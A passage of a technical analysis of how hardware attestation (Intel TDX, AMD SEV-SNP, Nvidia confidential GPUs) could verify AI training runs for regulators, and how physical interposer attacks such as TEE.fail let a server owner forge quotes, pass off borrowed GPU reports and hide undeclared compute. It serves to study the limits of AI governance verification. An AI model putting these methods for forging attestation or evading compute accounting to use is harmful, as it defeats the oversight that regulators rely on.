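An outside verifier learns about the GPU only through the virtual machine, because it is not at either end of the channel. Gu and colleagues describe the GPU's report as covering the GPU's own components, without identifying the virtual machine or the host processor. In the start-up sequence they reconstructed, the GPU proves its identity to the virtual machine, but the virtual machine does not have to prove anything to the GPU.

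The verifier therefore infers from the TDX quote that approved software is running in a confidential virtual machine, and then that the GPU passed the software's check, because the software would not have used it otherwise. If somebody has forged the quote, the virtual machine may not exist and the check may never have happened.

With their forged TDX attestation, Chuang and colleagues could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They did not have to forge the GPU attestation, because nothing in it contradicted the claim that the GPU belonged to their machine. A random number from the verifier shows that a report is recent, but it would not expose the substitution, because a GPU in another building can also sign a recent report.

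| What the verifier would conclude | Evidence for it | If the TDX quote is a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine Nvidia GPU signed the report | GPU report | Still true of a GPU somewhere |
| That GPU has approved firmware and is in confidential mode | GPU report | Still true of that GPU |
| The approved software is running in a confidential virtual machine | TDX quote | Unsupported |
| The approved software is using that GPU | TDX quote, and the software's own check | Unsupported |

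Using a more reputable verifier does not solve the problem. Intel runs an online service that checks a TDX quote itself, forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service, and returns both results in a single signed token. Each company is well placed to check signatures from its own hardware, but both checks can succeed if the quote was signed with a stolen key and the GPU report is genuine. Neither check shows that the quote and the report came from the same machine.

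### The notebook service and the language-model front end

TEE.fail demonstrates the consequences on two applications that rely on Phala's dstack toolkit. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, and the other is a front end for a large language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

According to Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*, the CPU and GPU attestations together let a remote client verify that exactly the expected software, including the operating system and the language model, is running untampered on genuine Intel and Nvidia hardware.

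In the demonstration, the operator could have read a notebook user's code and data and changed the results, while a user who relied on the attestation would have believed that the operator could not see either. The operator could also have read prompts sent through the language-model front end, and the attestation did not establish which model was running. A user of that front end would have believed that their prompts were private and that the advertised model had produced the answers.

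Phala's description also overstates what the GPU measures. It lists the hash of the loaded GPU program among the GPU's measurements, but Gu and colleagues describe hashes of firmware and configuration, which the verifier compares with Nvidia's reference values. Nvidia cannot publish a reference value for a customer's own program. Evidence about the model or the training code therefore has to come from the virtual machine, even when none of the hardware is compromised.

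### The GPU's keys, memory and firmware

The borrowed report was genuine, so the TEE.fail team did not need to extract a GPU key, read the GPU's memory or alter its firmware. Gu and colleagues infer that only a dedicated security processor on the GPU can access the Device Identity Key. The GPU's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked chips inside the GPU's own package, so there is no memory slot for an interposer.

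Accounts differ on whether the GPU encrypts this memory. *C8s* describes Nvidia's confidential mode as extending memory encryption to it. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU processes them, and that access rules keep the host out. If they are right, the packaging is the main obstacle to a physical attacker, because there would be no encryption to break after getting through it.

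Nvidia's threat model excludes opening the package to probe the memory or internal connections. Gu and colleagues explain that the dense, layered construction makes this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This would discourage someone with one stolen GPU more than a developer that owns tens of thousands and can afford to ruin some. But a developer has little reason to attack its GPUs' keys, since they will sign genuine reports whenever it asks.

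Gu and colleagues review published physical attacks but mention none that extracted a Device Identity Key or successfully probed a confidential GPU's on-package memory. Two teams, in 2020 and 2021, reconstructed neural networks by eavesdropping on memory traffic or on traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and a GPU. Confidential computing now encrypts this traffic. A third team, in 2022, used a GPU's electromagnetic emissions to spy on its users.

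Firmware is a more familiar target. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that disturbing a chip's power supply can make an unprotected device accept firmware that its manufacturer never signed. The paper covers AI accelerators in general and does not report such an attack on Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Altered firmware should also change the GPU's measurements, so an attacker would have to defeat the measuring step as well.

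### Attempts to bind the GPU to its host

The simplest way to link the two pieces of evidence is to embed one in the other. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* combines the Nvidia report with details of the machine and puts them in the user data field of the TDX quote. This is an improvement if the processor is uncompromised, because an operator cannot later swap in another GPU's report without invalidating the quote's signature.

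But that signature comes from the CPU side, so anyone with an extracted PCK can sign a quote that contains a GPU report from elsewhere.

Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft engineers are working on a common format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The July 2026 version of their draft standard, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), is meant to prevent one component from standing in for another. It includes an optional field in which the verifier states whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" (true, false or unknown), but it does not specify what evidence would justify answering "true".

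A deeper change would connect the GPU to the confidential virtual machine in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is an industry standard for bringing a device inside a virtual machine's protected zone. Intel calls its host-side version TDX Connect. Trusted software on the host checks the device's identity and firmware, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the device. Once the device is accepted, it can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link.

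This technology has arrived slowly. Intel said that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect and that Nvidia planned matching support for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. It expected the surrounding software to be ready only later in 2025. Gu and colleagues found from the notes for Nvidia's driver version 590 that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only the older exchange through shared memory. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. Intel still described its *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface* (2026), from the same month, as a work in progress. The draft by Kostal and colleagues allows the GPU's result to indicate TDISP mode, but its sample token shows the older mode.

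TDISP would make it much harder to attach the wrong GPU to a genuine confidential virtual machine. It would not stop someone who has the host's PCK, because they could forge a quote without running the TDX software that performs the checks. The forged quote could describe a virtual machine with a properly attached GPU when neither exists. Xeon 6, which supports TDX Connect, is on Intel's list of processors affected by TEE.fail.

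Having the GPU sign the link instead would not be enough. For example, the virtual machine could request a GPU report with the hash of its own public key in place of the random number. The GPU would sign that hash, but it cannot determine whether the key belongs to a confidential virtual machine or an ordinary program. If Nvidia made the GPU require a CPU attestation first, the attacker could forge the signature on that attestation.

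AMD hosts resist a passive interposer better because the VCEK stays on the processor die. If approved software included the GPU's report in an SEV-SNP report, an owner who could only record memory traffic could not forge the combination. An active interposer might still tamper with the data before the Secure Processor signed it.

According to Secret Labs, Phala responded to TEE.fail by joining other TEE projects in Proof of Cloud, a consortium whose members vouch that servers are in data centres that prevent physical access. That response did not rely on a binding between GPU and host that would survive the extraction of the host's key, and no public description of dstack appears to claim one. Phala now tells users that its attestation report describes its gateway (the server that passes on their requests), and that evidence about the systems running the models varies by provider.

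### Servers with eight GPUs

Gu and colleagues' test server had eight H100s, a common arrangement for training. Such a server can supply eight GPU reports, each signed with a different key, but they all reach the verifier through the same host. An owner who has extracted that host's PCK can therefore forge the account of what all eight GPUs were doing.

A verifier could still use the GPU reports to count GPUs, since each report comes from a distinct genuine GPU, and the firmware measurements would remain valid. But the reports would not show that the eight GPUs were in the same server or had worked on the same training run. The owner could collect reports from its own idle GPUs in one room while others did the undeclared work, so it would not need to borrow them from a stranger.

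Kostal and colleagues also stress that a combined attestation describes the machine only at the moment the verifier collects the evidence. Their draft assumes that the set of components stays fixed afterwards and requires the system to block any change, such as adding a GPU while the machine is running. If the quote is forged, the verifier has no evidence that the system blocks such changes.

During training, GPUs in a server also exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, which bypasses the CPU. Nvidia's first confidential computing software for Hopper allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode allows several but, for performance reasons, encrypts only PCIe traffic, not data on NVLink. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker on those links could observe or alter what the GPUs send each other. The owner of a Hopper server might therefore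 be able to change the results of a training run even if every attestation report were genuine.

Blackwell closes this gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on both PCIe and NVLink. The verifier still receives a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate report for the GPU. The draft by Kostal and colleagues does not yet cover this use because it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. A verifier of a multi-GPU training run would need additional rules for NVLink connections before relying on the draft's "provably bound" field.

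## Training records attested by the developer that owns the machines

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 of its own servers, each with eight GPUs and one confidential virtual machine. It wants to convince a regulator that it used only the code and data it declared, so it sends a self-attested training record with four parts:

- 1,000 CPU attestation reports and 8,000 GPU reports
- a hash of the training code
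- a hash of the data list, which gives the name and hash of every training file
- a signed log with the hash of each checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training), ending with the finished model

The launch measurement in a CPU report covers only the software present at start-up, so that software has to hash the training code and the data list before loading them. It also generates the key that signs the log, then puts a combined hash of the code, the data list and the public key into the report's 64 free bytes. A regulator that trusts the report can trust those hashes and the key, and therefore every log entry signed with that key.

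*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) has a longer list of training claims, including software libraries, the type of accelerator, start and end times, and settings such as the learning rate. A digital signature binds all of these claims to the hash of the finished model and shows who made them. Attestation reports are supposed to add evidence that does not depend on the developer's word.

Intel's set-up guide for TDX lists what a verifier can check in a quote. The certificates should lead back to Intel, the platform's components should be recent enough, the measurements should match the expected ones, and the free field should contain the expected key or random number. The guide says that checking the certificates and signature guarantees that a genuine Intel CPU generated the quote, but this is true only while the signing keys stay secret. A forger with an up-to-date server's Provisioning Certification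 Key (PCK) can produce a quote that passes all four checks.

Examining the quote more closely would not help, because a signature check gives the same result whether an enclave or a laptop produced the signature. The regulator might catch a forged quote that lists firmware that did not exist at the time, but a careful forger would avoid that mistake.

### What each attack gives the owner

For a training record, the attacks differ mainly in whether they let the owner read memory, alter it or forge whole reports. Every attack in the table also requires control of the host software, which the owner has.

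| Attack | Platform and memory | Type | Physical access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Active, with an altered module | One handling of a module | Alters memory, so a report shows another image's measurement; fixed by firmware |
| Battering RAM | Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Active interposer | Board stays in place during the attack | Reads and alters SGX enclaves; puts an old measurement into an AMD report |
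| WireTap | Scalable SGX, DDR4 | Passive interposer | Up to 45 minutes | Reads the attestation key, which can forge SGX quotes |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Passive interposer | Minutes, by published accounts | Reads the PCK, which can forge SGX and TDX quotes; on AMD, reads keys inside the virtual machine |
| DDRop | Scalable SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, including DDR5 | Active interposer | Brief | Alters memory by keeping old data in place |
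| Borrowed GPU report | Nvidia GPU with a TDX host | Neither | None beyond the theft of the PCK | Passes off another computer's GPU as part of the attested machine |

A developer with current Intel servers could read keys, alter memory and forge attestation reports. With current AMD servers, it could read the keys of its own training software and alter memory, but nobody has published a way to extract the key that signs the reports.

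### Hardware, code, data and checkpoints

The next table applies these three capabilities to the record's claims. It treats each capability separately and assumes that everything else works as designed.

| Claim | Owner reads the log's signing key | Owner alters memory | Owner forges reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine hardware did the work | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| The stated code ran | Survives | Doubtful | Fails |
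| The run used the stated data | Survives for the data list | Doubtful | Fails |
| This checkpoint came from this run | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| No other run took place | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

If the owner can forge reports, they prove very little about the hardware. A thousand different PCK certificates show that 1,000 genuine Intel platforms existed and that somebody obtained their keys. The developer may have since sold those servers or used them for something else. The GPU reports still come from 8,000 genuine GPUs, but if the quote is forged, there is no evidence of what work those GPUs did.

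The claim about code is that the approved software started and then kept running unaltered. Reading the log's signing key does not make either part false. But an owner who can alter memory could put an old measurement into the report, as Battering RAM did on AMD, or change what the program does after the approved software starts.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that attestation of machine-learning systems covers a snapshot of the initial configuration. Even with sound hardware, an attacker who exploits a bug in a library such as PyTorch can replace the weights or redirect the program after launch without changing the evidence. Their remedy checks the program's memory writes and indirect function calls while it runs. They tested it on requests to two small classifiers, a much lighter workload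 than training a large model. The requests took 1.07 and 2.13 times as long on average.

The paper addresses outside attackers, but a developer writes its own training code. It could leave a bug in the version it submits and exploit it during the run. The regulator would then have approved the program's hash without understanding everything the program could do, so the quality of its review limits how confident it can be in the code.

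The hash of the data list shows that the measured software read the listed files. An owner who can alter memory might change the data after the software hashes it and before it reaches the GPU. Changing terabytes of text this way would be laborious, but a small change might be enough to plant a particular behaviour in the model.

Unlisted data can also shape the model without any attack if the run starts from weights that an earlier, undeclared run produced. The record therefore has to cover the starting weights, and the regulator has to know whether they were random. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which proposes a method for certifying training without repeating it, describes whole pretraining runs as the hardest case. The method can show that a developer used additional data without identifying it.

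The claim that a checkpoint came from the run is the weakest of the four, because anyone who reads the log's signing key from DRAM can sign the hash of any model. On AMD, the claim would no longer depend on that key if every checkpoint had a fresh attestation report.

The hashes in the record still bind the developer despite all of these attacks, because they depend on the hash function and not on the hardware. Once the developer has given the regulator the hash of a finished model, it cannot substitute another model with the same hash. If it deploys different weights and the regulator obtains them, the regulator can detect the mismatch. The same is true of the data list. Given these attacks, a record made on Intel hardware is worth about as much as the signed claims in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. It holds the developer to a definite statement, which is useful in court, but does not show that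 the statement is true.

### One owner behind 1,000 reports

A thousand valid reports would be overwhelming evidence if each came from someone with an independent reason to be honest. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes this argument for networks with many operators. If several operators run the same workload, one honest operator who notices a different result is enough to expose the others. If ten operators each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being dishonest, the chance that all ten were dishonest would be one in ten billion.

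A developer with 1,000 servers is a single operator. If it decides to cheat, it can cheat on all of them, so a one-in-ten chance of dishonesty stays one in ten however many servers it has. The effect of the record on the regulator's opinion can be written as

odds of dishonesty after the check = odds before × q

where q is the chance that a dishonest developer could produce a record that passes. (An honest developer's record is assumed always to pass.) With odds of 1 to 9 before the check, a q of 0.01 brings them down to 1 to 900. If q is 0.9, they only fall to 1 to 10. TEE.fail raised q for any developer able to repeat published research.

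Extra reports lower q somewhat because the forger needs a separate key for every server in the record. The forger's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of servers, whereas having independent owners would multiply the assurance.

Using hardware from several vendors could help more. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design for running AI safety benchmarks inside TEEs, notes that the parties could repeat every step on several vendors' technologies and choose later which attestation to trust. A developer that owned both Intel and AMD servers would have to deceive the regulator on both, and reports from current AMD servers are harder to forge. But while repeating a benchmark is cheap, repeating a large training run could double the cost of the model.

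### Keys extracted after the run

Attestation reports have no date. If a report includes a random number from the regulator, somebody must have signed it after the regulator chose the number, but nothing in the report shows that it existed by a particular day.

Suppose a regulator asks in 2028 about a model trained in 2026. The developer could then extract its servers' keys and sign new reports with a more acceptable data list. If the regulator received nothing in 2026, it could not tell the new reports from originals. For the same reason, an honest developer could not prove that its 2026 record wasn't forged later.

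A developer could also use this doubt to disown a genuine record. If an old report became embarrassing, the developer could leak its own key and claim that someone else had forged the report.

AMD's chips derive the secret for each firmware version by repeated hashing, so a leaked secret exposes the keys for that version and earlier ones, but not newer ones. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains that AMD deliberately allows a chip to derive older secrets so that a machine can still attest to an older version. On third-generation EPYC processors, the paper's software-only attack recovers the root seed, from which an attacker can derive the keys for every version. Archived reports from those chips are now doubtful unless someone can show that they existed before the attack was feasible.

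The remedy is for an outside party to timestamp the record as the run proceeds. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning experiments, the researcher combines the hashes of each epoch's checkpoints in a Merkle tree at the end of that epoch (a pass through the training data). A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes in which changing any item changes the single hash at the top. The researcher records the top hash on a ledger and can later prove that a particular checkpoint was in the tree. A regulator could replace the ledger by keeping dated copies of the hashes.

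Timestamps prevent a developer from rewriting its record afterward, and a key that leaks later does not cast doubt on earlier reports. The developer can still forge reports during the run and have them timestamped the same day. It could even make up checkpoint hashes, since any string of the right length looks plausible until someone asks for the checkpoint itself. *SciCheck* requires the developer to provide checkpoints and re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training.

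The key may also have leaked before the run began. In the Intel support forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a user named Elod asked how to restore confidence in a machine after a PCK leak. Elod noted that an attacker could extract the key months or years before installation, for example from a second-hand processor, and use it later. Elod also asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, and whether an owner could combine them with a physical audit and a locked enclosure to ensure that nobody had compromised the key before the machine was sealed. The thread contains no reply from Intel. Locks do nothing about a key that has already leaked, so the owner has to replace that key and have the old one rejected.

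A timestamp from before October 2025 makes a TDX attestation somewhat more credible, because TEE.fail was not yet public and a forger would have had to work out the attack independently. Few companies would have tried, though an intelligence agency might have.

When Intel revokes a certificate, verifiers reject every report that relies on it, including genuine ones. A regulator could still accept a report that it received and timestamped before the key leaked, but only if it knew when the leak occurred.

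### Runs outside the record

Attestation reports could not establish that no other training run took place, even if no one had ever broken a TEE. Each report is evidence of something a machine did. If the developer owns 1,200 servers and submits reports from 1,000, the record contains nothing about the other 200 and may not reveal that they exist.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, splits the checking of a developer's declarations into three tasks: confirming that they are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nothing is missing. TEEs were built for something close to the first two. The third is a problem because, as Gloria Z points out, the hypervisor on an attested server could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring.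 TEEs isolate the two virtual machines from each other, so the approved one cannot be used to monitor the other.

Only a little hidden computing is needed. Gloria Z takes a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and supposes that 1% of the capacity goes unreported:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

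The total of 10^24 operations is the strict threshold for a training run in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The calculation assumes that the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of that speed, the hidden run would take about 290 days, which is still short enough to worry a regulator.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats declared and undeclared computing as separate problems. To check for undeclared computing, a verifier has to account for all the work in known data centres and establish that no hidden ones exist. Attestation from the declared servers cannot show that there are no hidden data centres, and it helps account for the work in known ones only if the verifier already has a complete list of their chips.

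With such a list, a verifier could try what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting in their 2024 MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The developer registers what each chip did and when, the verifier confirms the entries, and the two work out whether enough chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small facilities.

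Forged reports would also undermine this accounting, because a server training a secret model could appear in the register as busy with declared work. The draft treaty does not rely on attestation to rule this out, and requires the owner to switch the chips off where the verification methods cannot give sufficient assurance. Inspectors on site or another approved method must then confirm that the chips stay off.

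### Insiders, cost and exposure

A fair objection is that large frauds are hard to keep secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls an interposer attack in a large cloud data centre "loud" because it would involve so many people. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that a cloud company would be foolish to order thefts from its customers when a single whistleblower could destroy the business.

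Much of the risk of being noticed in that example comes from the break-in, which an owner doesn't need. The company could also have technicians install the boards without telling them what it will do with the keys.

Beyond the equipment, the attack requires labor and downtime, but both are small compared with a training run that occupies the cluster for months, so they would not protect a training record. At 15 minutes per server, the longer of the two published figures for TEE.fail, extracting keys from 1,000 servers would take 250 hours. One technician could do that in about six working weeks, plus the time to open and restart the machines. If each server were out of service for two hours, the developer would lose the equivalent of two hours of the whole cluster's time. A few specialists would also need months to get the attack working.

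The underlying secret is harder to keep. If the false record hides a banned dataset, the researchers who prepared the data know about it. If it hides an entire model, so do the people who trained and tested it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and whether they stay loyal.

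Each view seems right for a different kind of developer. A private company whose engineers often move to competitors would seriously risk exposure, at least where the law protected whistleblowers. A state project could choose its staff for loyalty and punish disclosure. In both cases, the protection against fraud comes mostly from the chance that staff will reveal it, and they would have the same secret to keep if the developer had sent the regulator an unsigned spreadsheet. Attestation means that a few hardware specialists must also join the conspiracy and that the developer can't pass the fraud off as a clerical mistake.

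### Remote intruders, other staff and mistakes

The same record is much better evidence that no one without physical access to the servers has tampered with the training data. If an intruder breaks into the developer's network and swaps a training file for a poisoned one, the file's hash will no longer match the data list. Without physical access, the intruder cannot use an interposer to extract a key and cover up the change. An employee who tried to add a banned dataset remotely would have the same difficulty.

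The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* needs no physical access, so reports from third-generation EPYC servers are weak evidence even when the only threat is a remote intruder who controls the host. Chantasantitam and colleagues also warn that an intruder who exploits a bug inside the running virtual machine can change the training without changing the launch measurement.

Honest mistakes are more common than either kind of attack. An engineer may start the run with last month's code, or one server in a thousand may load an old configuration. Comparing the servers' reports would reveal the one that differs. Schnabl and colleagues similarly note that attestation in audits can catch somebody who mixes up the results or deploys the wrong version of a model.

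The record may therefore be more useful to the developer's own management than to the regulator. Managers can rely on the hardware to check whether their staff or an intruder has interfered with a run, provided that they control access to the server rooms. A regulator can rely on the record only to the extent that it already trusts the managers.

### How proposals treat the owner's physical access

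Several proposals for attested AI audits rely on memory encryption more than the interposer attacks justify. Schnabl and colleagues include physical adversaries in their threat model and write that isolation and full-memory encryption deny those adversaries access to data in use. They published before the interposer attacks of autumn 2025, though they cite BadRAM as a reason to be able to revoke vulnerable software images. They tested their prototype with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and they state that everyone involved has to trust Amazon. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption Intel and AMD use and would not stop an Amazon insider with physical access.

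*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says TEEs protect code and data from "even the hardware owner". That claim is too strong for every server TEE in the table of attacks, though the paper also concludes that attesting AI workloads for governance still requires research and development. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats a company's statement that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues follow the chip vendors in placing physical attacks out of scope.

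Researchers studying international agreements have been more cautious because they assume the inspected party may cheat. Scher and Thiergart wrote a year before TEE.fail that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. They suggest physical inspections where the technology is inadequate. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to circumvent the chips' verification features until research progresses substantially, and note that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

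Gloria Z addresses the owner's position most directly, noting that the inspected parties have physical access to the chips and calling key extraction through bus interposition "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting. Gloria Z is still optimistic that years of testing and more open hardware could solve the problem of physical attacks, and considers trust in the vendors who create and certify the keys a harder problem. That ranking may be right for future chips, but it is too hopeful for servers already in use, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption engine.

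As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a self-attested record of a large training run. RAND's guide lists AICert, Mithril Security's tool for verifiable training, but describes it as still under development in August 2025 and unfit for production use.

The closest published example is an evaluation in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential benchmark prompts. The test used a TDX virtual machine and an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud, so Google owned both the model and the machine. The setup was meant to keep the model's weights hidden from the evaluators and the prompts hidden from Google.

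The paper argues that a cloud provider would have to collude with the hardware manufacturer to break these guarantees, and that neither the host nor the cloud operator can forge a report. With the TEE.fail attack, a provider willing to open its own servers could break them without the manufacturer's help. The paper cites none of the interposer attacks. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, which required the evaluators to trust Google more. The evaluators accepted the arrangement knowing this, and knowing that they could not inspect all of the code because removing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering work.

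## Memory encryption that would resist an interposer

A verifier would not need to trust a machine's owner as much if the memory encryption could withstand an interposer. Intel's client SGX processors had such encryption, although it covered only a small part of memory. It combined three features that neither Intel nor AMD combines in its server TEEs: ciphertext that changes on every write, an authentication code on each block of memory, and a tree of counters whose top stays on the processor.

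### Counters, authentication codes and the tree

Client SGX keeps a counter for every 64-byte block of memory and increments it on each write. It encrypts each 16-byte piece P of the block as

C = P ⊕ E(address, counter)

where E is AES under a secret key. The same data at the same address gets a new ciphertext every time, so an attacker cannot build the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on.

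Used alone, this method would be easier to tamper with than today's server encryption. If an attacker flips one bit of C, the same bit of P flips after decryption. Someone who knew that a program had stored a 0 could turn it into a 1 without the key, whereas under XTS the change would scramble the whole 16-byte block. The counters also have to be protected from tampering. If an attacker made the processor reuse an old counter value for new data, the old and new ciphertexts would differ exactly where their plaintexts differ (C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂), and anyone who knew one plaintext could calculate the other.

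A message authentication code protects against tampering. It is a short value that the processor calculates from the ciphertext, the address and the counter with a secret key, stores in memory, and recalculates to check the block when reading it back. Without the key, an attacker can only guess the right code for altered data. In *SEVurity*, Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2020) attacked an early EPYC processor that lacked this protection. When they moved the ciphertext of plaintext m from address p to address q, it decrypted to m ⊕ T(p) ⊕ T(q), where T was an address-dependent value they could calculate. Starting from a few megabytes of known plaintext, they could run code of their choice in a protected virtual machine.

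An authentication code does not stop replay, because an old block still matches its old code and old counter. The processor must check each block against the current counter value, but it cannot fit all the counters on the chip. A terabyte of memory contains 17 billion blocks, whose 56-bit counters would fill about 120 GB. The processor therefore stores the counters in DRAM too and protects them with further levels of counters, each smaller than the last, until the final level is small enough to keep on the chip.

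*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) explains Intel's design with a tree over four blocks. Suppose the processor has written the blocks 3, 1, 5 and 2 times. DRAM holds these four counters and a code calculated from them and from a counter on the chip, which stands at 11. When the processor writes the first block again, its counter goes to 4, the on-chip counter goes to 12, and the processor recalculates the codes. An attacker could then put back the old block, counters and codes, which were valid when the on-chip counter was 11. The processor now checks the counters against 12, so it finds that their code is wrong and detects the replay.

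The processor also has to check the counters before it writes. Otherwise an attacker could set the fourth counter back just before a write to the first block, and the processor would calculate a valid code for the false number.

| Element | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| New ciphertext on every write | Dictionaries, as in WireTap and TEE.fail | Altered or replayed data |
| Authentication code on each block | Altered data, or data moved from another address | An old block with its old code |
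| Counter tree with its top on the chip | Replay, as in BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop | Watching which addresses a program uses |

Gueron says that hiding addresses was never an objective of client SGX's memory encryption. The Membuster attack could therefore use the visible addresses to recover text from client SGX in 2019, though constant-time code protects against that kind of leak.

### The engine in client SGX

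By default, the engine set aside 128 MB of memory. Enclaves could use 96 MB of it, and most of the rest held codes and counters. Each 64-byte line of the tree contained eight 56-bit counters and one 56-bit code, so it could protect eight lines below it. The tree had four levels in DRAM, and its top was in a 4 KB memory on the chip.

If a code did not match, the engine discarded the data and locked the memory controller, which froze the machine. Restarting it generated new keys, so an attacker got one guess per restart, with a 1 in 2^56 chance of success. Gueron estimated that a successful forgery would take about two million years even if an attacker could restart the machine every millisecond.

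He also explained why attestation depends on freshness. Without it, an attacker could record the memory of a forged enclave and later replace a properly loaded enclave's memory with the recording. The processor would then report the identity of the legitimate enclave while the forged one ran. The 2024 BadRAM attack on AMD servers was very similar, but it replayed the launch measurement instead of the program.

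The protection caused a fairly small slowdown in programs that fitted into the 96 MB. Gueron ran a Go-playing benchmark on ten inputs and measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%. A read that had to check the whole tree needed six lines from DRAM instead of one, but the engine kept recently used counters in its own small cache. If the block's counter was in that cache, the read needed only two lines.

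### From 512 MB to 1 TB

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these guarantees to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. SGX's designers had expected small enclaves, but Johnson and colleagues write that customers had started putting whole applications inside them.

The number of blocks determines the depth of the tree. 512 MB is 2^29 bytes, or 2^23 blocks of 64 bytes. Seven levels of an eight-way tree cover only 8^7 = 2^21 blocks, so the tree needs eight. A terabyte has 2^34 blocks. Eleven levels cover 2^33, half of them, so the tree needs twelve. The 4 KB on the chip can hold 512 counters, which replace the top three levels.

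| Protected memory | Blocks | Levels in full | Levels in DRAM | DRAM reads per block, with nothing cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 MB | 1.6 million | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 512 MB | 8.4 million | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 GB | 268 million | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 TB | 17 billion | 12 | 9 | 11 |

Protecting about ten thousand times as much memory raises the number of reads only from 6 to 11, but the larger tree also fits less well into the cache, so more reads have to go through many levels. *VAULT* (Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian, 2018) adds that most business servers already run their memory channels near capacity, so the extra reads delay useful ones. The codes and counters also take up about a quarter of the protected region, which would be 256 GB out of a terabyte.

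Johnson and colleagues considered storing more counters on the chip instead of adding levels, but that storage has to grow in proportion to the memory. A terabyte with only four levels in DRAM would need 32 MB of on-chip counters instead of 4 KB.

Taassori and colleagues simulated how much protection slows programs that use memory heavily. With SGX's small protected region, the processor kept swapping data in and out, and programs ran on average 5.55 times slower than without protection. Extending the tree to all of memory reduced the slowdown to 1.71 times but used 25% of the capacity. With their own design, VAULT, the slowdown was 1.5 times and 4.7% of the capacity was used.

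VAULT uses shorter counters that share a common prefix, so one line holds 16 to 64 of them instead of eight. A tree that was 64-way throughout would cover a terabyte in six levels instead of the twelve an eight-way tree needs, because 64^6 = 8^12. But when a short counter overflows, the processor has to re-encrypt every block that shares its prefix.

A 50% slowdown would be hard to sell to cloud customers. It might matter less for training, where GPUs do most of the computation and hold their working data in their own memory. A processor could also use a full tree to protect a small memory region for signing enclaves, and XTS for everything else. In principle, that would have protected Intel's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from TEE.fail, though an active interposer could still have altered the training program.

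Intel kept the full protection on another exposed connection, the link between the processors in a two-processor server. Johnson and colleagues describe this link as encrypted, with integrity and replay protection. It is easier to protect than memory because both ends can count the messages. An ordinary memory module has no keys and keeps no count, so the processor has to do all the checking.

### The authentication code in TDX

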